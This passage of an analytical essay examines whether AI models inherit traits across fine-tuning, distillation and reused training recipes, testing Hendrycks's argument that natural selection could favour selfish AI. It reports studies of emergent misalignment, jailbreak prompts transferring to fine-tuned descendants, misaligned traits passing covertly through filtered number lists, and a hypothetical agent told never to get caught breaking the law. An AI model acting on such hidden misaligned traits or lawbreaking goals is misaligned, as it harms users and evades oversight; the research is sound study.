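Rao and colleagues also tracked the adapter's weights during training, because earlier work had found that an adapter's weights changed direction suddenly around the time misalignment appeared. They saw one such turn but found no consistent relation between changes in the weights and changes in behaviour.

Ogawa and colleagues compared closeness in weights with closeness in outputs across 25 small family trees, which they built by repeatedly fine-tuning three base models on tasks such as solving mathematical problems and summarising text. Linking the models with the closest weights recovered every link between parent and child. Linking those with the most similar outputs, and using the known base model to work out the direction of descent, identified the right parent for only 51% to 62% of models, depending on the test examples used. The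 measures differ slightly, because the weight test did not require identifying which model in each pair was the parent, but the gap is large.

They also tested what descendants kept from an ancestor's training. On the ancestor's actual training examples, the descendant in 22 of 24 comparisons assigned higher probability to the correct answers than the original base model did. On new examples of the same tasks, this was true in only 46% of comparisons. The descendants had kept traces of particular examples but no reliable advantage at the task.

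Fine-tuned models may also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. Ogawa and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues, who designed prompts to break the safety training of a base model. Those prompts worked better on models fine-tuned from that base model than prompts designed for unrelated models did.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026), a study of how pretraining carries over to fine-tuning, comes close to measuring heritability for several traits at once. It measures how well models' confidence matched their performance before and after fine-tuning, using models pretrained on nine different mixtures of data. For models with 240 million weights, the correlation between the two stages was 0.73 on commonsense questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it was −0.41, so the models with the best-matched confidence before fine-tuning tended to have the worst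 afterwards. With only nine mixtures, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, although it was almost the same for models with a billion weights.

A single measure of how much two models resemble each other, whether based on their weights or their average behaviour, would hide such differences. Retention has to be judged separately for each trait and each kind of later training. The direct test for the selfishness that concerns Hendrycks would be to fine-tune several models that differ in how selfishly they act, all in the same ways, and see whether the most selfish parents have the most selfish children. The test would have to observe what the children do, because the charter models show that a child can repeat its parent's principles without acting on them.

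## Inheritance measured in public families of models

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. Anyone can download the weights of a public model, fine-tune them and upload the result, and many developers record which model they started from. The site therefore holds far more parents and children than any laboratory experiment.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these records to study inheritance across 1.86 million models. They found that related models resemble each other more than unrelated ones do, as retention requires. But they compared descriptions of the models and didn't test how the models behave.

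### Building the family trees

Each model on Hugging Face has metadata that gives its name, task, licence, languages and other details. A tag in the metadata can name the model's parent, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees. The tree that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models across five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, of which 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tuned models. Only two of the 18 have children of their own.

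To compare relatives, the researchers used only links made by fine-tuning. They left out merged models, which have several parents, as well as quantized copies and adapters, which are much less likely to have offspring. This left 191,072 parent-child pairs. Only about 21% of the children also had a recorded grandparent, and 6% a great-grandparent. Some trees that include other kinds of link are nearly 40 generations deep, but most recorded lines are too short for improvements to build up over many generations.

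Laufer and colleagues treated the metadata as a model's DNA. They counted how often each common term appears in it and gave more weight to terms that few models have, which turns each model into a long list of numbers. The similarity of two lists, u and v, is

similarity = Σuₖvₖ / (√Σuₖ² × √Σvₖ²)

The similarity between two models is 1 if their lists are proportional and 0 if they have no terms in common. If one model has the terms "English" and "translation" and another has "English" and "summarization", all with equal weight, their similarity is 0.5. The team also tried two other measures, and applied all three to model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models. All six versions gave the same general pattern.

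### Resemblance within families

Related models of every kind were more similar to each other than two models picked at random. Models of the same generation were more alike than models one generation apart, and those were more alike than models two generations apart. Siblings were also more similar to each other than to their parent.

Laufer and colleagues used an easier test than the comparative standard. They drew random pairs from the whole site, not just the parent's generation, so a pair could include an image generator and a translation program. A family of language models would pass this test even if its members had inherited little beyond being language models. The result supports retention, but comparing each child with other possible parents of the same kind would be a stronger test.

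The similarity of siblings is more surprising. If children differed from their parent only through random errors, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would have errors of its own. Suppose a trait varies among siblings with variance V, and their average differs from the parent's value by D. Then the average squared distances are

parent and child: D² + V

two siblings: 2V

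Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent when D² is greater than V, so their shared shift must be larger than the typical spread among them. Laufer and colleagues likewise conclude that mutations are fast and tend to go in the same direction.

Part of the shift may come from the records. Siblings share a tag naming their parent, and the parent doesn't have that tag. About 30% of derived models also have cards that software generated automatically, and children whose cards use the same template will look alike however they behave.

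The similarity of siblings also does not show how strong inheritance is. Take four parents that score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for flattery. The slope of offspring on parent is 1 if every child scores exactly one point less than its parent, and zero if every child scores 2.5. In both cases, siblings have identical scores, and parent and child differ by one point on average.

### Changes that run in one direction

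For individual traits, Laufer and colleagues defined the mutation rate of a link between parent and child as

1 − (values they share / all the values that either has)

If a parent lists English, French and German and its child lists French, German and Spanish, they share two of the four languages listed between them, so the rate is 0.5. A model has only one licence, so for licences the rate is 0 or 1.

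Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child links, and tasks changed in 23%. Two permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up just over 60% of reported licences, so unrelated models would often match by chance, but probably far less than 85% of the time. Children therefore seem to inherit licences in the comparative sense.

When traits changed, they mostly changed in a consistent direction. The researchers ordered the 20 most common licences to best fit the changes between them. The ordering matched the more frequent direction of change for 132 of 140 pairs of licences, and it matched 84% of individual changes. Because it was chosen to fit the data, it would match more than half of the pairs even if the directions were random, but 132 out of 140 is hard to explain that way. Google's Gemma licence and two of Meta's Llama licences came near the start, and more permissive licences came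 later.

About 95% of changes in task followed a similar ordering. It ran broadly from extracting features of data, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Base models often list many languages, while their descendants tend to list one or a few, usually including English. Parents' model cards are about twice as long as their children's.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are evolving under environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products and a preference for openness that outweighs fear of legal enforcement. The changes in licences may have a simpler explanation. Google and Meta wrote the Gemma and Llama licences for their own models, so a developer who fine-tunes a model from elsewhere has little reason to adopt either. Changes would then run mostly from these licences to general ones, whatever developers preferred.

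In the Price equation, these changes between parent and child are a transmission bias and are not themselves evidence of selection. Averaging the difference between child and parent over every link counts a parent with ten children ten times, which is how the transmission term E(w ΔZ) weights it.

Suppose half of all base models list only English, and that half has as many derivatives as the multilingual half. If developers make a third of the multilingual models' derivatives English-only and keep the languages of all other derivatives unchanged, the English-only share rises from 50% of base models to 67% of derivatives without any selection. Selection for English would require English-only models to have more derivatives than others. The dataset records each model's parent, so researchers could calculate this selection term for any trait in the metadata.

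Even a positive selection term wouldn't show that the trait caused the success. In a founder effect, for example, descendants share a trait because the few ancestors that started the population happened to have it. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses the same dataset to track the spread of models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Such models were common across the site well before they became common in the main families of language models.

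### Settings and tags that children keep

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for inheritance. The study compared models' configuration files, which contain the settings software needs to rebuild a model's architecture before loading its weights. Each setting has a key, such as "hidden_size", and a value, such as 768. Across about 151,000 parent-child pairs, children kept on average 98.2% of their parents' keys and 88.4% of their parents' tags.

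These percentages cover only the names of settings, not their values. A child model can keep the setting for numerical precision but store its weights at a different precision. Ajibode and colleagues also shortened tags, so "license:mit" became "license". A child that replaces a Gemma licence with an MIT one therefore counts as keeping its parent's tag, although Laufer's team would record a mutation.

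High overlap would also be expected without descent. Two models with the same architecture have practically the same keys even if developers trained them separately from random weights. Some keys are nearly universal, and 68 of them appeared under every method of reuse that the team analysed. A key that every model has does not vary, so the regression slope of offspring on parent is undefined.

Some settings could affect a model's success. For example, users may prefer a quantized model because it runs on a cheaper computer. But quantization settings were among those that children most often added, so in these cases the parent didn't have them to pass on. The 98.2% is therefore weak evidence that models inherit anything selection acts on.

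The same study shows how incomplete the public records are. Ajibode and colleagues could find a licence for only 41% of 317,133 language models, and a method of reuse for 47%. Many configuration files identify the parent only by a temporary folder on somebody's computer. These missing links could bias measurements of inheritance if they are not missing at random. Developers who record a parent may also be more likely to copy its description, which would make recorded families look more alike than unrecorded ones.

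*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights, so reusing an architecture or code isn't enough. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 as separate families because each is listed as its own base model. Family trees defined in these ways leave out inheritance through shared designs or data.

### Working out ancestry from the models themselves

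Because records of ancestry are unreliable, researchers have tried to infer it from models' weights or behaviour. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows a method that geneticists use to compare populations. It treats a prompt as a gene and the possible next words as versions of that gene, then measures how often two models produce the same words. *LLM DNA* (2025) reduces each model's behaviour to a short list of numbers. Its comparison of 305 language models detected relationships that developers had documented, as well as undocumented ones.

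Shang and colleagues test whether a child's knowledge and the changes made by fine-tuning add up to the parent's knowledge. This test requires more information: the weights of both models, the weights from which the parent's own training started, and pairs of models whose relationship is already known, which they use to train a scoring program.

In families of small image classifiers, the typical scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparent and grandchild, and 0.39 to 0.45 for one generation further. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. These scores aren't heritabilities, and they probably exaggerate the drop from parent to grandparent, because the researchers trained the program to score direct parents higher than other models. But great-grandparents still scored well above unrelated models, so some trace of the great-grandparent survived three rounds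 of fine-tuning.

The method detected 97% of true relationships among language models based on Llama 3.1 and 99% among those based on Qwen 2.5, and it wrongly classed 1% to 2% of unrelated pairs as related. It did worse when the researchers disguised an image classifier's descent by distilling it into a different architecture. It detected 76% of these cases when the distilled model was 65% accurate at its task, and 36% when the distilled model was 49% accurate.

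Ogawa and colleagues designed a method for models whose weights are unavailable. It measures the probability each model assigns to the correct answers on several tasks. Fine-tuning on a task raises this probability for that task, and descendants tend to keep the increase. If developers fine-tune a base model on mathematics and then fine-tune the result on translation, the final model will be better than its true parent only at translation, but better than the base model at both tasks.

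The method scores a possible parent by taking the child model's largest improvement over it and subtracting the larger of the second-largest improvement and the largest decline. Suppose a base model is trained to gain 0.6 in mathematics, and the resulting model is then trained to gain 0.5 in translation. The final model's true parent, the mathematics model, scores 0.5, and the base model scores 0.1. A sibling trained on summaries would also score 0.1 if the final model were 0.4 worse than it at summarizing. The program then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

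This method correctly identified 74% of parents with the original training examples and 56% with new examples of the same tasks. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in most of the trees, and always naming the base model as the parent would have been right 32% of the time. The results varied a good deal. On trees built from an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the method did worse with only new examples than always naming the base model would have.

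The method also assumes that the investigator knows the base model and every task used, and that no model is missing. Public collections will often not meet these conditions. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) adds that real models often come from a few bases and training recipes and differ only in minor details, which makes it harder to tell which model is the parent.

Successful reconstruction is still good evidence of retention. A method can pick out the true parent only if the child has kept something that distinguishes this parent from other candidates, which is what the comparative standard requires. But what the child keeps need not affect its success. Paternity tests mostly use stretches of DNA with no known effect on the body, so they can identify a father without predicting his child's height. The drop from 74% to 56% without the original training examples suggests that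 Ogawa and colleagues' method is partly detecting similar markers.

### Measuring the inheritance of behaviour

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that populations of whole trained models have heredity, variation and differential reproduction. It treats training as the development of an individual, and competition between lineages of finished models as selection. But its proof assumes heredity, so it can't show how strongly models inherit a particular behaviour.

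*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) comes closer to measuring inheritance. It tested several ways of predicting the benchmark scores of models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B. A simple average based on lineage correlated at 0.37 with the models' actual overall scores, but at only 0.18 with their scores for following instructions. A method that combined lineage with results on individual test questions reached about 0.7 for both. So lineage helps somewhat to predict performance. But these correlations measure the accuracy of the predictions, not the slope of offspring on parent. They also concern ability, which may pass to a model's successors more or less reliably than honesty does.

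What is missing is a regression of children's behaviour on their parents'. Researchers could choose public models with many derivatives and give parents and children the same test, for flattery or deception perhaps. If parent i scores Zᵢ and has nᵢ derivatives with an average score of Z′ᵢ, the slope is

b = Σnᵢ(Zᵢ − Z̄)(Z′ᵢ − Z̄′) / Σnᵢ(Zᵢ − Z̄)²

where Z̄ and Z̄′ are averages that also count each parent nᵢ times. Without this weighting, heavy retraining of the most popular parents could go largely unnoticed.

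The same data would give the transmission term, which is the average of Z′ᵢ − Zᵢ with the same weights. To calculate the selection term, researchers would also have to test models that nobody built on and compare the average of all potential parents with the weighted average Z̄.

Random variation in test results would make inheritance look weaker than it is. If a fifth of the variance in parents' scores came from chance, a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.8. Testing each parent repeatedly would reduce this error. A shared environment could make inheritance look stronger than it is, so the best comparisons would use parents whose derivatives come from many different developers.

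A few popular parents could also dominate the result. If one model has 500 derivatives and 50 others have ten each, the effective number of parents, (Σnᵢ)²/Σnᵢ², where nᵢ is the number of derivatives of parent i, is only about four. A study of these thousand derivatives could then provide little evidence about inheritance in general, although it would describe the largest family well.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as success. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, but the most downloaded was a model that detects explicit images. Counting children is right for studying what passes to new models, while downloads better indicate which traits users encounter.

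Hugging Face doesn't have the lineages of closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, because their weights and training records are private. Large companies may also retrain their models much more heavily than developers who publish theirs, so a slope measured on public models might not apply to closed ones. The companies have their own earlier versions and training records, so they could run the regression themselves.

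## Training new models with reused architectures, data and outputs

The claim that AI development always has retention is hardest to defend when a company trains a model from random weights, because the new model inherits no weights from an earlier one. Hendrycks argues that "retention still occurs, as highly effective architectures, datasets, and training environments are reused". A training environment is a set of tasks, often simulated, in which a model acts and receives rewards. He compares the effect of architectures, datasets and training environments on a new model to the effect of surroundings on a person.

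### Inheritance or a shared environment

In *Natural Selection in the Wild* (1986), the biologist John Endler required a consistent relationship between parents and offspring that is "at least partially independent of common environmental effects", which rules out resemblance due only to a shared environment. Godfrey-Smith quotes this condition alongside Lewontin's later wording, which lacks the clause about environmental effects.

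In a hypothetical field with one wet patch, plants on the patch grow tall and drop their seeds nearby, so their offspring are tall too, while plants on dry ground have short offspring. The slope of offspring height on parent height is therefore positive. But the resemblance is due to the water, so a tall plant's seed would grow into a short plant if it landed on dry ground. If tall plants make more seeds, the wet patch gets more crowded but no larger, and the field doesn't fill with tall plants.

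In Hendrycks's comparison, reused datasets seem like the wet patch, the kind of influence Endler excludes. Whether they are depends on how developers share them.

If the four models that scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 for flattery were all trained from random weights, with the same architecture, data and training environment, their scores differed only by chance, perhaps because of the starting weights or the order of the training examples. New models made in the same way will average 2.5, whichever old model their developers admired. Old and new models will be alike in many respects, but the slope of new scores against old ones is zero, so the success of the more flattering models has no effect on how much the next generation flatters.

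Now suppose there are two recipes, each consisting of an architecture, a dataset and a training environment. Recipe P produced the models that scored 1 and 2, and recipe Q produced the models that scored 3 and 4. Developers who want a successor to a model reuse its recipe, but they can't reproduce its luck, so successors score 1.5 on average with P and 3.5 with Q. If the model that scored 2 has one successor, the model that scored 3 has two and the model that scored 4 has five, the average score of the successors is (1.5 + 7 + 17.5)/8 = 3.25.

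A model's score here is its recipe's average plus a chance part. A successor has the same recipe average and a new chance part, so the covariance between old and new models is just the variance of the recipe averages, and

slope = Var(recipe) / (Var(recipe) + Var(chance))

In the example these variances are 1 and 0.25, which gives a slope of 0.8. If P had instead produced the models that scored 1 and 3, and Q the ones that scored 2 and 4, the recipes would average 2 and 3. Chance would then account for most of the differences between models:

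| How developers make the new models | Slope | Average of the new models |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe for everybody | 0 | 2.5 |
| Two recipes, averaging 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 2.75 |
| Two recipes, averaging 1.5 and 3.5 | 0.8 | 3.25 |
| Copied weights | 1 | 3.5 |

Reused recipes can meet Endler's requirement. If the company that used P switched to Q, its next models would average 3.5, so the resemblance depends on the recipe, not the company. Unlike the wet patch, a recipe can produce any number of models, and developers use it more often because its earlier models succeeded. Hendrycks is right that models trained from scratch can have retention, but his comparison with human surroundings is a poor reason for thinking so, because a recipe works more like something inherited.

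Other causes of resemblance between models are not copied along with the recipe. One company's models may flatter users because its managers like flattery or its customers reward it. A rival that copied the recipe would not acquire those managers or customers, and these influences are closer to what Endler excluded.

For selection to occur, success must also affect which recipes developers reuse. If each company made two new models a year with its own recipe, however successful its models were, the slope in the example would still be 0.8, but the average would stay at 2.5.

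### Recipes as the things that evolve

The recipe for training a model may evolve even if a model trained from random weights has no parent and so can't itself belong to a lineage. Hendrycks often writes about designs as if they evolve. In his fictional account of how people lose control of AI, "some designs will spread while others will perish", and companies with less capable designs copy better ones. He describes something similar among web browsers, where Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its replacement, Edge, on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

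On this view, the recipe replaces the weights as the replicator, and the trained model is more like an organism's body. The model affects how often developers reuse its recipe, but later models inherit nothing that happened to it by chance.

This answers the objection, but it changes what selection can achieve. For large models, generations often last months rather than the minutes Hendrycks imagines, and there are far fewer recipes than running copies. Selection among fixed recipes also can't raise the average score above that of the best recipe. In the first two-recipe example that limit is 3.5, although one model has already scored 4. To raise the average further, developers have to change a recipe and keep the change.

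Developers may not know a recipe's average, because large training runs are expensive and a company will usually train its biggest model only once. If the company gets a 4 from a recipe that averages 3, it may choose the recipe for a quality that the next model won't have.

Goals and dispositions are especially hard to retain, because a recipe doesn't fully determine them. The architecture leaves them almost entirely open. The data matter much more, but small differences in data can be decisive. Tice and colleagues greatly reduced a model's misaligned choices by adding documents that made up about 1% of the training text. Two recipes that are 99% identical may therefore produce models with quite different characters.

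Chance can matter too, since three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became broadly misaligned in only one of two training runs. Those runs started from trained weights, so differences between models trained from scratch could well be larger.

Developers can measure the role of chance by training several small models with each of several recipes, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data within each recipe. If models made with the same recipe differ in honesty about as much as models made with different recipes, the slope for honesty is close to zero, though the slope for arithmetic could still be close to one. In that case, a company's successive models could become steadily more capable through evolution without their goals evolving.

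### How alike separately trained models are

Models from different developers already have much of their design in common. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, notes that DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are still similar in structure to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the changes it lists are refinements, such as a different way of representing word order and a more efficient way of attending to earlier words.

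The differences that remain can spread from one company to another. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. The same method or a close variant later appeared in three other companies' models, Kimi K2, Mistral Large 3 and GLM-5. A developer can adopt this method and keep its own data, so parts of a recipe can be passed on intact, as genes are, without blending.

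Some parts of the architecture still vary between models. Many large models divide their layers into experts, smaller networks, only a few of which process any given word. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) contrasts DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of small experts, with Llama 4, Grok 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which have fewer and larger ones. Selection can act on differences like this one, though this one has no obvious connection with selfishness.

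Resemblance in behaviour is harder to judge, because two good models will agree whenever both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

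Random choice is a low standard because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so comparing pairs of models is more useful here. On the larger leaderboard, pairs from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer to roughly 40% of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Models with a common origin are therefore more alike than others, as the comparative reading of retention requires, but most of the agreement is also found between models that share neither company nor architecture.

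Even those extra points don't measure what recipes alone pass on, because the leaderboards include models that developers derived from one another. When two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built from the other, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

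More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. Part of the reason may be that some of the few questions a very good model gets "wrong" have mistakes in the answer key. But developers may also be converging on the same methods, which would leave less variation for selection to act on.

Later studies of narrower subjects also found strong agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared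 with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. The models come from different companies, so copied weights are an unlikely explanation.

The evidence from creative writing is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests and used a program to score how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors seemed to fall into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

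Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the original study had compared these scores with those of responses to unrelated requests, which have little in common. They instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. A high score may therefore reflect little more than a shared subject and style. But the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. In a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest were spread across many other ideas. Neither team measured how similar people's responses would be.

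Even if different models really did produce very similar outputs, that would be weak evidence for retention. When every model already uses the same metaphor, no one model's success can make it more common. If anything, the similarity shows a lack of variation among models.

### Teachers and students

Developers who start from random weights can still give a new model something like a parent by training it on another model's outputs. In distillation, the student often learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. Shown a picture of a lynx, a teacher might give "lynx" a probability of 70%, "cat" 29% and "truck" 1%. A student that learns to match these figures also learns that a lynx looks more like a cat than like a truck. The usual measure of the student's error is

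−Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the teacher's probability for answer k and qₖ is the student's. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Companies that can only use a teacher through its public service often see just its text, so they train the student to write similar text.

A student of this kind, whatever its architecture, can resemble its teacher more than it resembles other models. If the teacher flatters people in the training examples, the student learns to flatter. But the student learns only from behaviour shown in the examples. If the teacher is deceptive only in rare circumstances that the examples don't include, a student that started from random weights has little to learn the deception from.

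Even a trait that affects the teacher's answers may not pass to the student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of training models not to rely on misleading patterns, such as cows usually appearing on grass. Ordinary distillation did not consistently preserve the benefit, and many students relied on such patterns more than their teachers did. Distillation worked best when teacher and student were similar in size, and starting the student from the teacher's weights helped. A student can therefore learn a task from its teacher without acquiring the teacher's resistance to misleading patterns.

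Most new models also learn from text that people wrote, which weakens inheritance from any one teacher. Suppose a tenth of the text that shapes a model's flattery comes from a flattering predecessor, and the rest comes from people whose average flattery stays at 2.5. If the new model reflects the mixture, the slope is 0.1, and the human text pulls each generation back toward 2.5. Even with a selection differential of one point in every generation, the total rise in average flattery could never exceed 0.11 points. If models wrote half of the text, the limit would be one point.

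The large effect of Tice and colleagues' extra documents shows that real training does not simply average its data, so a small share of model-written text could have more influence than averaging would predict. People may also start to write like the models they use, which would change the human writing that later models learn from.

A new model has an identifiable parent if a company trains it on the outputs of the company's own best model, but not if the company trains it on text collected from the web. Many models' outputs are mixed together there, so the new model inherits from a shared pool.

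### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. They made a teacher by instructing a language model to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They threw away any response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
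4. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked this student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student named the teacher's animal much more often than the original model did. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, note that the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher its preference by fine-tuning instead of by instruction. Cloud and colleagues also trained students only on filtered numbers from a misaligned teacher, and some of the students' answers became misaligned.

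*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen 2.5, a much smaller open model, it appeared for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

The transfer worked mainly when teacher and student came from the same starting model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason, which a simplified version shows. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's be θ + d, where d is a small change. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this step agrees with the teacher's change, take the product of the two:

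d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

This is a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or makes no progress that way, even if the prompt is about random numbers. If d was a small training step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will usually increase its own preference for owls too. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, and the product could then be negative as easily as positive.

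The argument covers one small training step, but fine-tuning takes many, so experiments are needed to show how far it applies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes a test by Cloud and colleagues on a small network that recognised handwritten digits. A student network could learn from outputs with no meaningful connection to the teacher's trait, as long as both networks started from the same weights.

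Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of two language models, Gemma and Llama, and used the same noisy copy of each model as teacher and student. The noise made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. It should have weakened the effect if meaningful associations carried the preference, as when a cat lover writes more nines because cats have nine lives. They conclude that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal. A model with different weights has different accidental connections, so the same numbers don't have the same effect on it.

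Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a single pattern in the model's activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes text. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifted its activations in a certain direction, and the student learned a similar shift. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference. Even between identical models, some traits are not inherited this way. For Qwen, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not pass on, and adding the corresponding shift to the original model did not produce them either.

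This route also works only under some conditions. Nief and colleagues found that it worked when they trained low-rank adapters but not when they trained all of the weights, and Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with low-rank training. It also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the standard instructions from its training and in 12.9% with no instructions.

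Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students chose the teacher's animal almost every time. This may be partly because Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 lists for each animal and Nief and colleagues used 10,000.

Some kinds of hidden inheritance don't require a shared starting model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) cites work in which biases passed between different model families through ordinary prose, even after researchers had removed explicit mentions of them.

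Subliminal learning of the original kind adds little to retention in a model trained from random weights, because it works best between models that already share most of their inheritance through copied weights. Between such models it could matter a good deal. For example, if a company used one version of a model to write training data for another version of the same model, a preference could reach the second version even though nobody reading the data would notice it. If a rival company trained its own base model on the same data, that model would probably not acquire the preference.

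### When copied text loses variety

Training on model-written text can also remove variation. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a language model degraded when they fine-tuned each generation on text written by the previous one. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and later generations produced repetitive or meaningless text. The researchers called this model collapse.

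Much of the loss of rare kinds of text from one model to the next comes from sampling. Suppose a company trains each model on 100 texts generated by the previous one, and 1% of the first model's texts are of some rare kind. The chance that none of the 100 is of that kind is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the next model can't pass the kind on.

Variety can be measured by the chance that two texts picked at random are of different kinds. If each model trains on n texts sampled from the previous model and reproduces their proportions exactly, this chance falls by a fraction 1/n per generation on average. With 100 texts, 37% of the original variety is left after 100 generations. The average level of a trait such as flattery has no tendency to rise or fall, but there is less and less variation for selection to act on.

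This assumes that each generation's text replaces the last. Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that keeping the original data and adding the new text to it could prevent collapse. This works because one more batch only slightly changes the proportions of a pool that already holds t batches of n texts. By the same calculation, the expected loss of variety from that batch is a fraction 1/(n(t + 1)²). Over all future generations, these losses total less than 0.65/n. With 100 texts per batch, the pool would keep more than 99% of its variety forever, whereas replacement loses 1% in the first generation.

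Shumailov and colleagues' result therefore shows the danger of one way of using model-written text, and companies that keep their older data can avoid the worst of it. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination from synthetic data as a possible reason different models write alike, but they did not test this, and shared human data could have the same effect.

Model collapse also needn't make models from different companies more alike. Suppose two companies start with the same collection of texts, half of them flattering, and each then trains only on its own models' latest output. Sampling will eventually leave each company with only flattering texts or only plain ones, and they have an even chance of ending up different. If they do, each company's new models will keep the style of its old ones, and customers could favour one company over the other. Neither company could recover the kind of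 text it had lost without using older data or its rival's texts.

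## Whether inheritance directed by developers supports the risk argument

AI companies choose which models to build on and try to train unwanted traits out of the next ones, whereas nobody does either for wild finches. An AI population can therefore have variation, inheritance and differences in fitness while people decide much of what it inherits. Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether this weakens his warning.

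### Artificial selection and natural selection

Artificial selection is selection by people, as when a farmer breeds from the cows that give the most milk. Hendrycks accepts that developers select AI systems in this way. His main argument doesn't distinguish artificial from natural selection because, as he explains in an appendix, people often select whatever keeps them competitive.

Suppose the head of an AI company would prefer to release a cautious model, but releases a bolder one because she expects to lose customers otherwise to a rival whose model will do more. If she had refused, the rival would have gained customers and money, and more of the next generation would have come from its models, so bolder models would have spread anyway. Hendrycks concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

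Hendrycks illustrates the danger with two instructions that companies might give to AI agents. One agent must never break the law, and the other must never get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and has some profitable options the first lacks. A responsible company could refuse to use the second agent, but a less responsible one might not. He adds that selecting against selfishness may come too late once people depend on the agents, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

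In his view, anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible must show either that it won't occur or that it will be weak, which would require slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. Like his lecture slides, this list leaves out inheritance.

Hendrycks also cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". This is a good reason to say that breeding meets the conditions for natural selection. A herd's milk yield rises through the same variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction whether a farmer or a drought determines which cows have calves. But the remark doesn't imply that farmers and droughts would produce cows with the same traits.

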